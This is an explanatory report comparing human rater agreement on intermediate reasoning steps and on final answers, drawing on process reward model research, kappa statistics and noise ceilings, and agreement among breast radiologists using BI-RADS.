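# How much human raters disagree on intermediate reasoning steps and on final answers

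## Reasoning steps, final answers and why radiology is used to compare them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer. People who train and test these models can judge only the final answer or every step leading to it. They make mistakes either way, and two people do not always agree about the same step. How often they disagree matters because models learn from these judgements and researchers use them to grade models. The figures on disagreement about AI reasoning are few and scattered. Radiology has far more, because radiologists write down intermediate findings as well as a conclusion when they examine a scan, and other radiologists can read the same scan again.

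### Traces and labels

A trace is the written chain of steps by which a model reaches its answer, including the last line, where the answer stands. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained models on grade-school arithmetic and printed some of the traces. One problem concerns Sam, who wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week. He sells 20 over the weekend, 15 on Tuesday, 12 on Wednesday and 18 on Thursday, and his shop is closed on Monday and Friday. By how many crates does he miss his target? He sold 65, so the answer is 55. Slightly condensed, the model's trace runs:

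1. 120 − 20 − 15 − 12 − 18
2. 120 − 55 = 65 crates
3. Target 120, sold 65, so the shortfall is 120 − 65 = 55

Line 2 is wrong. The four sales figures add up to 65, not 55, so the subtraction should leave 55 crates. Line 3 then uses the incorrect result, 65, as the number of crates sold. That is the correct number sold, so the two errors cancel out.

An outcome label is a judgement on the final answer or end result alone. Sam's trace gets "correct". A step label is a judgement on one step of the trace, such as correct, neutral or incorrect. "Neutral" leaves room for doubt, for example about a step that is technically valid but a poor idea. Line 1 is correct and line 2 is incorrect. Line 3 is harder to label because everything in it is true but Sam reached it by accident, so its label depends on the convention. Uesato and colleagues asked raters to mark only the first major mistake, then counted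 everything from that point on as incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, stopped at the first wrong step and left the rest unlabelled. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had raters judge every step of solutions to olympiad problems and counted any step that rested on an earlier mistake as wrong.

Raters can also differ under a single convention. Uesato and colleagues randomly picked five traces that had a right answer but, according to a rater, a wrong step. Sam's trace is one of them. In another, the rater objected to a blank line before the answer, but the researchers would have accepted the trace.

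When Uesato and colleagues trained a model only on whether its final answers were right, raters found a wrong step in 19.8% of the problems it answered correctly. That figure is an average over raters. The rate was 7.9% if both raters had to agree that a trace contained an error, and 31.7% if one rater's objection was enough. This fourfold difference is due entirely to disagreement between raters.

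### What reward models learn from the labels

Both kinds of label can train a reward model, whose scores help to pick the best of several solutions or to steer another model's training. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to score a whole solution by its final result, while a process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step. In Uesato and colleagues' set-up, both models make a prediction after every step and differ only in their labels. The ORM predicts whether the solution will end in the right answer, and the PRM predicts whether all the steps so far are correct. For Sam's trace, the ORM would train on "correct, correct, correct" and the PRM on "correct, incorrect, incorrect".

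One common way to train a PRM, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write out, has the model give step *t* a score *r* between 0 and 1 and then adjusts the model to make this loss small:

−*y* log *r* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)

Here *y* is the label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The loss shrinks as the score rises if *y* = 1, and as the score falls if *y* = 0. The label is the only part of the formula that indicates whether the step is right, so a mistaken label moves the score as strongly as a correct one would, but in the wrong direction.

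To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores together. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a solution a score of about 0.60, so a long solution can score low even if each step scores high. They had each kind of reward model choose among up to 1,860 solutions to each competition problem. The PRM's choice had the right final answer for 78.2% of problems and the ORM's for 72.4%, though the two models were trained on different data. Uesato and colleagues had found a much smaller difference in final-answer accuracy between the two methods on easier problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies' results to having far more step labels. They also point out that a step label shows where the mistake is, whereas an ORM has to infer where a failed solution went wrong.

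### Why few steps get a second label

In mathematics, outcome labels take almost no work to produce. The answers to the problems Uesato and colleagues used are whole numbers, so a program can check them. But people have to label the steps, and they must be able to follow the mathematics. Uesato and colleagues accepted 21 of 91 candidates, those who found the first major mistake in at least three of four test solutions. They later discarded the work of four of the 21 because these raters disagreed too often with the others. This removed about a fifth of the training labels.

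Harder problems take longer to label. Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours for 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, about 16 minutes a step, including three rounds of review. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, still describe human step labeling as hard to scale, and much recent work tries to avoid it. One popular substitute restarts the model many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This measures whether a step tends to lead to the right answer rather than whether the step is correct, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic labels can still lag behind human ones. Many tests of these substitutes also still use human labels as the standard, so the reliability of human labels matters even to a team that trains without them.

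Having a second person independently label every step roughly doubles the cost of labeling, and a team with a fixed budget can usually get more from labeling new problems. Uesato and colleagues had a second rater for only 20% of their training problems, though they labeled their validation and test solutions twice. In *ProofVerifier* (2026), two undergraduates judged each of 864 proofs and a third settled disagreements, which took about 90 hours. For the training set of about 20,000 proofs, the team instead audited parts of the data. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about a given text, is an exception for step labels, because two people independently labeled every step of its test traces and another adjudicated.

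### How a radiologist reads an image

A radiologist, or reader, interprets a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) in stages. The reader first looks for anything that stands out, such as a mass or a group of calcium specks. For each lesion, the reader then picks descriptors from a fixed list of terms for features such as its shape or the look of its margin. Next, the reader assigns a final category, which gives the overall level of suspicion, and then recommends what to do.

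The fixed list comes from BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, which the American College of Radiology introduced in the early 1990s. Before then, according to *How to improve your breast cancer program*, radiologists used terms inconsistently, and many reports were neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. This confused the doctors who received the reports and made it hard for clinics to find out how often their radiologists were right. BI-RADS therefore combines a vocabulary and a standard layout for reports with a method for checking them against patients' outcomes. It was the first of several such systems. Cannella, Lanza and colleagues (2026) describe 16 of them in *RADS ALPHABET*, including ones for the liver, thyroid and prostate.

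A mass on a mammogram needs three descriptors: shape, margin and density. The 2013 edition offered three shapes, five margins and four densities, which makes 60 possible descriptions. An irregular, dense mass with a spiculated margin (one with lines radiating from it) is the most worrying, as StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, explains, while a round one with a sharp outline is more likely benign. The final categories run as follows:

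| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Not yet assessed | More images, or comparison with old ones |
| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Up to 2% | Another look in six months |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Over 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Over 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
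| 4C | High suspicion | Over 50%, under 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Known | Treatment |

Kaplan and Aydemir (2026), in *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?*, follow one case from the description of a mass to the choice of category. A 50-year-old woman without symptoms has a 12-millimeter mass with a wavy outline. Under the 2013 edition, the reader calls the shape oval and the margin "microlobulated". That margin counts as suspicious, so the reader most likely assigns category 4A and the woman has a biopsy. The current edition, v2025, has dropped "microlobulated" for mammograms and added "lobulated" as a shape. The reader now records the wavy outline as part of the shape, describes the margin as sharp or indistinct, and weighs these together with other features before choosing a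 category. Only the vocabulary for the intermediate steps has changed. Most of the evidence on reader agreement comes from the older editions.

### The two chains side by side

The descriptors correspond to the steps of a reasoning trace and the final category to the answer. The recommendation is a poorer match for the answer because under v2025 readers may decide it separately from the category, based on the patient's circumstances. Two radiologists can therefore agree on what they see and how suspicious it is but still recommend different things.

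Radiology is useful for this comparison because the same reader supplies both levels of judgement for the same image. If readers agree more on categories than on margins, the difference can't come from a change of raters or an easier set of cases. In AI work, people usually label the steps while a program checks the answer. Radiologists also share a vocabulary, whereas AI researchers haven't always agreed on what a step is. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) complain that every study of why AI agents fail builds its own throwaway labeling tool, and that the smallest unit worth labeling is still uncertain. Radiology also has an established kind of study in which researchers give several readers the same examinations and compare what they write down.

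A biopsy can also expose a mistake that several raters share, which agreement between them can't. In one large series that Kaplan and Aydemir cite, about 34% of category 4 findings and 81% of category 5 findings proved to be cancer. Women in categories 1 and 2 normally return to routine screening without a biopsy, so the evidence for them is whether a cancer is found later. A biopsy also tests only the conclusion, because it can show that a mass was malignant but not whether "indistinct" was the right word for its margin on the X-ray.

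The parallel is also loose in other ways. Radiologists describe what they see, while a rater of traces judges a claim that a model has already written down, often in confident prose. A radiologist can misjudge the shape of a mass and still get its margin right, but steps in a trace depend on earlier ones. One bad step invalidates a proof, whereas one doubtful descriptor may not change the final category. Radiology can therefore suggest how reliable expert judgement is at two levels of the same task, but its figures need adjusting before anyone applies them to traces.

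### What the comparison is for

The first question is whether experts agree less on intermediate judgements than on the conclusions they draw from them. A fair comparison uses conclusions that people must judge, such as whether a proof holds or whether a mass looks malignant. If a program instead checks final answers against a reference, there are no raters to disagree, so human step labels are bound to look unreliable by comparison. The program gives the same result every time, even when it is wrong, as it is when it passes Sam's trace.

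Even for proofs, comparing steps with final answers needs care, because Pandit and colleagues count a whole solution as wrong if any step is labelled wrong. Results at the two levels can then differ widely even though nobody has judged the whole solution separately. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models in their study, got more than half of its steps right but only four of its 72 solutions. A radiologist, by contrast, chooses the final category as a separate judgement after looking at the whole image.

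The second question is what the answer to the first implies about the noise ceiling for step labels. The noise ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could get when tested against imperfect labels. Researchers can estimate it from rater agreement, with some assumptions. They usually express agreement as kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance.

The last question concerns scalable oversight, the methods by which people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. PRMs are one proposed method, since a person who can't assess a long solution as a whole may still be able to check it a step at a time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that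 the evidence for PRMs comes mainly from mathematics and programming, and that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks steps whose answers can be checked individually. Step labels for such work would have to rest on human judgement. Bowman and colleagues propose testing oversight methods by having non-experts supervise a model and experts grade the result, with the experts' verdict as the upper bound on the quality of supervision. If experts disagree about the same step, that upper bound is itself uncertain.

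## How rater agreement is measured and the ceiling it sets on accuracy

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is percent agreement, the share of items to which both give the same label. Its weakness is that raters who favor one label will often match by luck. If two people each call 95% of steps correct and pick those steps at random, they still agree on about 90% of all steps. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

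κ = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*)

*Po* is the observed agreement. *Pe* is the agreement expected by chance if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is the amount by which the raters beat chance (*Po* − *Pe*) divided by the most they could have beaten it by (1 − *Pe*). It is negative if they agree less often than chance would predict.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, work through the records of two veterinary eye specialists who examined the same 60 dogs for a defect in the eye's drainage angle. Each specialist's grade led to a recommendation for or against breeding. For the left eyes, the results were:

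| | Examiner 2: yes | Examiner 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner 1: yes | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Examiner 1: no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 7 | 60 |

The examiners gave the same verdict on 53 of the 60 eyes, so the observed agreement, *Po*, is 0.883. By chance, both would say yes with probability 58/60 × 53/60 = 0.854 and both would say no with probability 2/60 × 7/60 = 0.004. The agreement expected by chance, *Pe*, is the sum of these, 0.858. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858), or about 0.18.

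Many papers describe kappa values using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, agreement is slight for values up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. The two specialists' kappa of 0.18 therefore counts as only slight agreement, although they matched on 88% of the eyes. Kowalska and colleagues consider such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, and on other scales 0.18 is poor.

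### Why a rare label lowers kappa

Kowalska and colleagues then altered the table, keeping the seven disagreements but changing the agreed cases to 27 yeses and 26 noes. Percent agreement was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77. Kappa was lower in the real table because of the prevalence effect. Nearly every eye in that table gets a yes, so chance alone would produce 86% agreement, which leaves little room to do better, compared with only 50% in the altered table.

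It is just as strong if the raters' accuracy stays fixed. Take two raters who each label 90% of wrong steps and 90% of correct steps accurately, and who err independently. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so *Po* is 0.82 whatever the mix of steps. Now suppose that a tenth of the steps are wrong. Each rater marks "incorrect" on 90% of those and on 10% of the others, which comes to 18% of all steps. *Pe* is then 0.18² + 0.82² = 0.705, and kappa is 0.39. The same calculation for other mixes gives:

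| Steps that are wrong | Steps each rater marks incorrect | *Pe* | Kappa | Marked steps that really are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 90% |
| A tenth | 18% | 0.70 | 0.39 | 50% |
| A fiftieth | 11.6% | 0.79 | 0.12 | 16% |

Kappa measures how well the labels separate good steps from bad ones in a particular collection, so it depends on the collection as well as on the raters. Raters with a kappa of 0.12 are therefore not necessarily worse judges than raters with 0.64. The low kappa still matters, because when only one step in fifty is wrong, five in six of these raters' "incorrect" labels are on good steps.

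Statisticians have proposed several alternatives to kappa. One of them, prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is 2*Po* − 1, so it stays at 0.64 in all three rows. Kilem Gwet devised another, AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) explains that AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. When both raters use each of two labels at the same rate, AC1 replaces *Pe* with 1 − *Pe*. It comes to 0.64, 0.74 and 0.77 for the three rows, so it rises as errors become rarer, although the raters are no better.

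On real data, the choice of statistic can change the conclusion about how well raters agree. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated AI benchmarks, three raters gave each item one of two labels. For one set of labels, all three agreed on 84% of the items and AC1 was 0.88, but a multi-rater version of kappa was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. Geijer and colleagues add that the Landis and Koch scale is unsuitable for AC1, so it can't be used to describe 0.88 as "almost perfect".

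Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting such figures alongside kappa, not instead of it. For step labels, the most useful addition may be the agreement on each label separately. For "yes" in the dog table, this is twice the number of joint yeses divided by the total number of yeses from both examiners, which gives 104/111, or 94%. For "no" it is 2/9, or 22%. The specialists almost always agreed on which eyes were acceptable but rarely on which were not. People who check reasoning are usually looking for the rare label, and an overall percentage can hide disagreement about it.

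But kappa can be high even when one label is rare. "No" was also rare among the right eyes, but the examiners disagreed on only one of 58 and kappa was 0.91. A low kappa also doesn't always come from prevalence. In *Stimulated Raman Spectroscopy for Intraoperative Glioblastoma Diagnosis* (Sippl, Stark and colleagues, 2026), 12 neuropathologists looked for seven features in images of brain tumors. On conventionally stained slides, they recorded abnormal variation in the cells in 80% of assessments and increased cell division in 22%. The split between present and absent is about equally lopsided for both features, so chance agreement is nearly the same, 68% and 66%. Yet kappa was 0.28 for cell variation and 0.03 for cell division. With 30 slides both estimates are rough, but the difference between them must come almost entirely from how often the raters disagreed.

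### Ordered categories, several raters and measurements

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, so two readers who put a lesion in categories 4A and 4B disagree as much as two who choose 2 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when the chosen categories are close. It assigns each disagreement a penalty, averages the penalties, divides by the average expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1. The penalty is proportional to the distance between the categories with linear weights, and to the square of that distance with quadratic weights.

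A made-up example shows how much this choice matters. Two readers sort 100 lesions by suspicion:

| | Reader 2: low | Reader 2: moderate | Reader 2: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1: low | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Reader 1: moderate | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Reader 1: high | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The two readers match on 60 lesions and are one category apart on the other 40. Plain kappa is 0.39, linearly weighted kappa is 0.52 and quadratically weighted kappa is 0.67. On the Landis and Koch scale, the same judgements therefore count as fair agreement with plain kappa and substantial agreement with quadratic weights. Merging "low" and "moderate", so that readers only judge whether suspicion is high, raises percent agreement from 60% to 80% and plain kappa to 0.52.

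Using fewer labels can lower kappa even when raters agree just as often. If two raters agree on 80% of items and all labels are equally common, kappa is 0.75 with five labels but only 0.60 with two, because chance matches are more frequent with two. But people also find it easier to agree when they have fewer labels to choose from, so merging labels may raise or lower kappa.

Fleiss' kappa, the version used in the benchmark study above, handles three or more raters. For each item, it calculates the share of rater pairs that agree. If two of three raters call a step correct, one of the three pairs agrees and the item scores 1/3. *Po* is the average of these scores over all items, and *Pe* is calculated from the overall frequency of each label. Every item needs the same number of labels, but different people can label different items.

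Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, defines it as 1 − *Do*/*De*, where *Do* is the observed disagreement and *De* is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers can define disagreement to suit unordered labels, ordered categories or numbers. Alpha can also be calculated when labels are missing, which is convenient when each rater covers only part of the data.

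The intraclass correlation is mainly for numerical ratings, such as the diameter of a lesion or a score out of 100. It is the share of the total variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between items, rather than from differences between raters or random error. Some versions describe the reliability of one rater, and others describe the reliability of an average over several raters, which is normally higher. Versions also differ in whether they count it as disagreement when one rater scores everything a little higher than another. Geijer and colleagues warn that nobody can interpret the result without knowing which version was used.

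### When a descriptor and a final category can be compared

Geijer and colleagues consider kappas from different studies comparable only in broad terms. If readers at one hospital reach 0.45 on the margins of masses and readers at another reach 0.60 on final categories, margins may or may not be harder to judge. A fair comparison needs the following:

- **The same raters.** Otherwise a difference in training or experience could explain the result.
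- **The same cases.** If readers describe margins only for findings that both of them call a mass, the kappa for margins leaves out their most basic disagreements.
- **The same statistic, with the same weights.** Final categories have a natural order, which invites weighting, while many descriptors have none. A weighted kappa for the category next to a plain kappa for the margin favors the category.
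- **Similar prevalence.** A descriptor that readers use for one lesion in fifty starts at a disadvantage against a category that they use for half.
- **A similar number of options.** Five types of margin against a choice between "biopsy" and "no biopsy" is an uneven contest.

Published studies that don't make a fair comparison can still be useful if they print the full table of counts, because readers can then merge categories or recalculate kappa with other weights. Small samples also make kappa imprecise. For the dogs' left eyes, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.38, so a second sample of 60 could easily have produced a kappa twice as high or close to zero. Even a fair comparison doesn't show why a conclusion is more reliable than its parts, because combining several judgements can itself raise or lower agreement.

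### From agreement to the noise ceiling

Kappa compares raters only with each other, so calculating a noise ceiling requires assumptions about how their ratings relate to the truth. One set of assumptions is that every step is either correct or incorrect, that two raters are equally accurate, and that their errors are independent given the truth. The last assumption means that when one rater misses a wrong step, the other is no more likely to miss it than any other wrong step.

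Write 1 for "incorrect" and 0 for "correct". Let *p* be the share of steps that are wrong and *q* the share that a rater marks incorrect. Both raters have the same *q*, a condition that statisticians call equal marginals. Let *J* be a rater's chance of marking a wrong step incorrect minus the chance of doing so for a correct step. For the 90% raters, *J* = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The derivation then has four steps:

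1. The covariance between one rater's labels and the truth is *J* × *p*(1 − *p*).
2. The two raters' labels vary together only because both follow the truth, so the covariance between them is *J*² × *p*(1 − *p*).
3. Dividing by the standard deviations turns covariances into correlations. Between a rater and the truth, the correlation is *r* = *J* × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *q*(1 − *q*)]. Between the two raters it is *J*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *q*(1 − *q*), which equals *r*².
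4. With equal marginals, *Po* − *Pe* is twice the covariance between the raters and 1 − *Pe* is twice the variance of their labels. Kappa is therefore the correlation between the raters.

So κ = *r*², where *r* is a rater's correlation with the truth. A perfect model's output is the truth, so its correlation with one rater's labels is also *r*, or √κ, which is the noise ceiling. If κ is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.80.

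In the balanced case, where half the steps are wrong and raters are equally accurate on both kinds, the result becomes simpler still. There *r* is 2 × accuracy − 1, so accuracy = (1 + √κ) / 2. The table adds the accuracy of a majority of three such raters:

| Kappa | Two raters agree | One rater is right | A majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 77.4% | 87.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 85.4% | 94.2% |
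| 0.7 | 85% | 91.8% | 98.1% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 97.4% | 99.8% |

A perfect model would score the figure in the third column if tested on one rater's labels, and the figure in the fourth if tested on majority labels. Both figures are well above the rate at which two raters agree, because a mistake by either rater can cause a disagreement. For example, two raters with a kappa of 0.5 disagree on about a quarter of the steps, but each is wrong on only about 15% of them.

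Majority labels are more accurate than a single rater's because independent mistakes seldom coincide. If three raters are each right 90% of the time, all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. When errors are rare, though, most of the steps that the majority flags can still be correct. If only 2% of steps are wrong, a step that the majority marks incorrect is wrong 41% of the time, compared with 16% for a single rater.

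Kappa alone doesn't determine accuracy when labels are unbalanced. The raters who were 90% accurate had a kappa of 0.12 when 2% of the steps were wrong, but the formula for balanced labels would put their accuracy at only 67%. The ceiling also depends on which score a benchmark uses. A perfect model tested on one of these raters' labels would have an accuracy of 90% but an F1 score of just 0.26. F1 combines the share of the model's flags that match the rater's with the share of the rater's flags that match the model's. The second share is low here because most of the rater's flags are on correct steps, which a perfect model doesn't flag.

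*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives a cruder limit that works for any number of labels in any mix. Raters agree at least as often as they are both right. The rate at which both are right is at least the product of their accuracies, provided that one rater being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right. If the raters are equally accurate, their accuracy is therefore at most the square root of percent agreement. The 90%-accurate raters agree 82% of the time, which gives a limit of 90.6%.

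### The idea in psychometrics and neuroscience

The square root dates to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how to correct a correlation for attenuation, the weakening that measurement error causes. Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* describes this as one of the starting points of the theory of test scores. In Spearman's formula, the observed correlation between two measures is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a model is perfect, the true correlation is 1 and its own output contains no error, so the observed correlation is the square root of the labels' reliability, which is √κ in the two-label case above.

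Spearman wanted to estimate the true correlation from an observed one, and researchers can correct a model's score in the same way. Suppose a model matches 86% of the labels from a rater who is 90% accurate. If their errors are independent, the model's real accuracy is (0.86 + 0.90 − 1) / (2 × 0.90 − 1) = 95%. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* gives a fuller version for medicine, with separate terms for the reference standard and for the people who interpret it. Such corrections depend on knowing how accurate the labels are. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker repeats a warning that correction is no substitute for precise measurement and doesn't improve the measures themselves.

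Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they test models of the brain, because showing someone the same picture twice doesn't produce the same scan. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) applies the noise ceiling to such scans. One way to estimate the ceiling starts by splitting repeated measurements into halves and correlating them. Each half holds less data than the whole, so a correlation of ρ is adjusted upwards to 2ρ/(1 + ρ). By the same formula, if single ratings correlate at 0.64, the average of two ratings has a reliability of 0.78.

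Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, estimate a range for the ceiling instead of a single value. For the upper bound, they compare each person's data with the group average, which gives too high a value because the average includes that person. For the lower bound, they leave the person out of the average, which gives too low a value. Their advice also applies to step labels. If the best model falls short of the ceiling, they recommend looking for a better model. If it reaches a ceiling far below 1, they recommend improving the measurements, because the existing ones can't reveal the model's remaining faults.

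### Shared errors and real ambiguity

The derivation fails if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose that half the steps are wrong and each rater is still 90% accurate, but every rater misjudges the same deceptive 5% of steps. Their other mistakes are independent. The raters now agree 90.5% of the time, and kappa is 0.81 instead of 0.64. The balanced formula then gives an accuracy of 95%, five points too high. It also implies that a majority of three would be right 99.3% of the time, but the real figure is 94.2%, and adding more raters could not raise it above 95%.

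Errors that raters share can also cause a benchmark built on their labels to rank a worse model above a better one. In this example, a perfect model matches one rater's labels 90% of the time, while a model that mislabels the same deceptive steps as the raters, and makes no other mistakes, matches them 95% of the time.

Medical statisticians see this effect when they can check a test only against another imperfect test. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which a new test detects 80% of infections, while the reference test detects only half but never gives a false alarm. If the two tests miss infections independently, comparing them gives the correct figure of 80%. If their results among infected patients have a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%.

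Agreement statistics can't reveal any of this, because they measure reliability (whether ratings are consistent with each other) and not validity (whether they capture what they are supposed to). Geijer and colleagues note that establishing validity requires an external criterion. A biopsy provides one for a final category but usually not for a descriptor. James points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement. If guidelines told raters to accept any step that leads to the right answer, raters would agree more often, but they would all pass the faulty subtraction in the trace about Sam's bread.

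Ambiguity causes a different problem, because the derivation assumes that each step has one true label. The last line of Sam's trace has no true label until someone chooses a labeling rule. If 60 out of 100 qualified raters would call such a step incorrect and 40 would call it correct, no single label can match more than 60% of them. Applying the square root here would produce an accuracy figure for the raters even though there is no true label to compare them with. James describes an alternative, which is to keep the whole distribution of labels and treat the 60/40 split as the target. A model could then get a perfect score by predicting how raters will divide. This suits steps where the rule itself leaves room for judgement, but not an arithmetic slip that 40 people overlooked, and it's impossible to tell from the counts alone which kind of step it is.

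### Why a model can surpass its raters

A noise ceiling limits the score a model can get on noisy test labels, but it doesn't limit how good the model can become. Many researchers have nevertheless treated agreement between raters as the limit of what a model can achieve. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed that rater agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance, and compared the two in 13 languages. In Albanian and Spanish, for example, the classifier did barely better than chance but came very close to the level of rater agreement.

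*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) used simulated raters to test whether agreement between raters limits how well a model can perform. Each item had a single numerical feature, and the higher it was, the more likely a rater was to label the item positive. Two raters each labeled all 100 test items and half of 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical model was trained on the pooled training labels. Over 100 runs, the raters agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model's agreement was higher because the raters' labels varied randomly around a shared tendency, which the model learned from the training data and applied without the random variation.

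The model exceeded the agreement between raters, 0.16, but stayed below the noise ceiling, which is the square root of 0.16, or 0.40.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. When they gave the raters different thresholds for a positive label, the model's advantage grew because it learned a threshold between the two, which put it closer to each rater than they were to each other. The model also outperformed the agreement between raters when the raters were much more consistent, with a kappa of 0.61, and when a second feature, hidden from the model, slightly influenced the raters. It fell short only in some of the settings with a hidden feature, mostly when its own answers were also partly random. This may explain why the ceiling seemed to hold for so long, since older language models missed much of what people respond to in a text. Even so, an earlier review that Richie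 and colleagues cite had found 20 systems that outperformed the agreement between their raters.

A model can also surpass its raters in real accuracy. Xu and colleagues cite a 1970 result from psychology in which a model trained to imitate experts' predictions was more accurate than the experts. Raters' random mistakes largely cancel out over many training examples, but the model learns the mistakes they share.

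Xu and colleagues test whether a model is more accurate than its raters by comparing their upper limit on the raters' accuracy with a lower limit on the model's. The lower limit is the model's score on labels that pool several raters' judgements. When there are two possible labels, this limit is valid if the model is right at least half the time on the items that the pooled labels get wrong. If the model's lower limit exceeds the raters' upper limit, the model is better than the average rater. Some models that classify sentiment or judge whether one sentence follows from another passed this test. A model that has learned its raters' shared errors could fail the condition for a valid lower limit, and nobody can check this without knowing the correct labels.

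*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) simulates true labels and human-like predictions to estimate the highest score that a dataset can support. A classifier that scores higher may have learned noise in the dataset. Experts usually agree 82 to 88% of the time on whether a recording of brain activity is abnormal, but *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that this range didn't limit the models' scores on one popular dataset. A single team had labeled that dataset, so a model could learn the team's judgement, including any habits that other experts would dispute. The study recommends new datasets that include judgements of each recording from a range of experts and evidence of what later happened to the patients.

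## Breast imaging: agreement on descriptors and on the final assessment

In many studies, breast radiologists each describe the same lesions and then decide how suspicious each one is. They take both the descriptors and the final categories from BI-RADS, which began with mammograms and has covered ultrasound since 2003.

### No formula turns descriptors into a category

BI-RADS has no rule for computing the category from the descriptors, so readers have to weigh the findings themselves. Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026), in *BI-RADS v2025*, explain that the category of a mass depends on its shape together with its margin, internal features, associated findings and clinical context.

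Guidance for MRI has been looser still. *Diagnostic Performance of DCE-MRI Breast Using Kaiser Score* (2025) notes that MRI categories, especially 3 and 4, have no exact guidelines for assigning them. The radiologists in *Are we ready to stratify BI-RADS 4 lesions* (2023) divided category 4 into 4A, 4B and 4C before BI-RADS officially did so for MRI. Under their clinic's guide, they added up a lesion's descriptors, but the numbers for 4A and 4B overlapped on purpose to leave room for judgement.

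Readers can therefore disagree about a descriptor and still agree on the category. *Observer Agreement Using the ACR Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS)-Ultrasound* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2007) shows a scan of a 57-year-old woman with invasive cancer. Two readers called the margin of her mass indistinct, one called it angular and one spiculated, yet all four chose category 4. Readers can also agree on the descriptors and disagree on the category. *Inter-reader agreement of the BI-RADS CEM lexicon* (Zarcaro, Santonocito and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old with cancer whose mass all three readers recorded as round, with an irregular margin and an even internal pattern. Two of them put it in category 5 and the third in category 4.

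The Kaiser score, a flowchart for breast MRI, uses a fixed rule to convert a reader's answers about up to five features into a number. Two readers who scored 142 lesions this way agreed with a kappa above 0.9. But among lesions that didn't form a mass, the score identified only 11 of 16 cancers, while ordinary BI-RADS categories identified all 16.

### Descriptors beside final categories

In *Breast imaging reporting and data system* (Berg and colleagues, 2000), five experienced radiologists with no specific training in BI-RADS read 103 screening mammograms. The figures below come from 86 cases that also had a diagnostic work-up. In *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography* (Lazarus, Mainiero and colleagues, 2006), five breast radiologists assessed 94 lesions that had all gone to biopsy. The 2006 study has separate kappas for the mammogram and ultrasound descriptors but only one for the final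 category.

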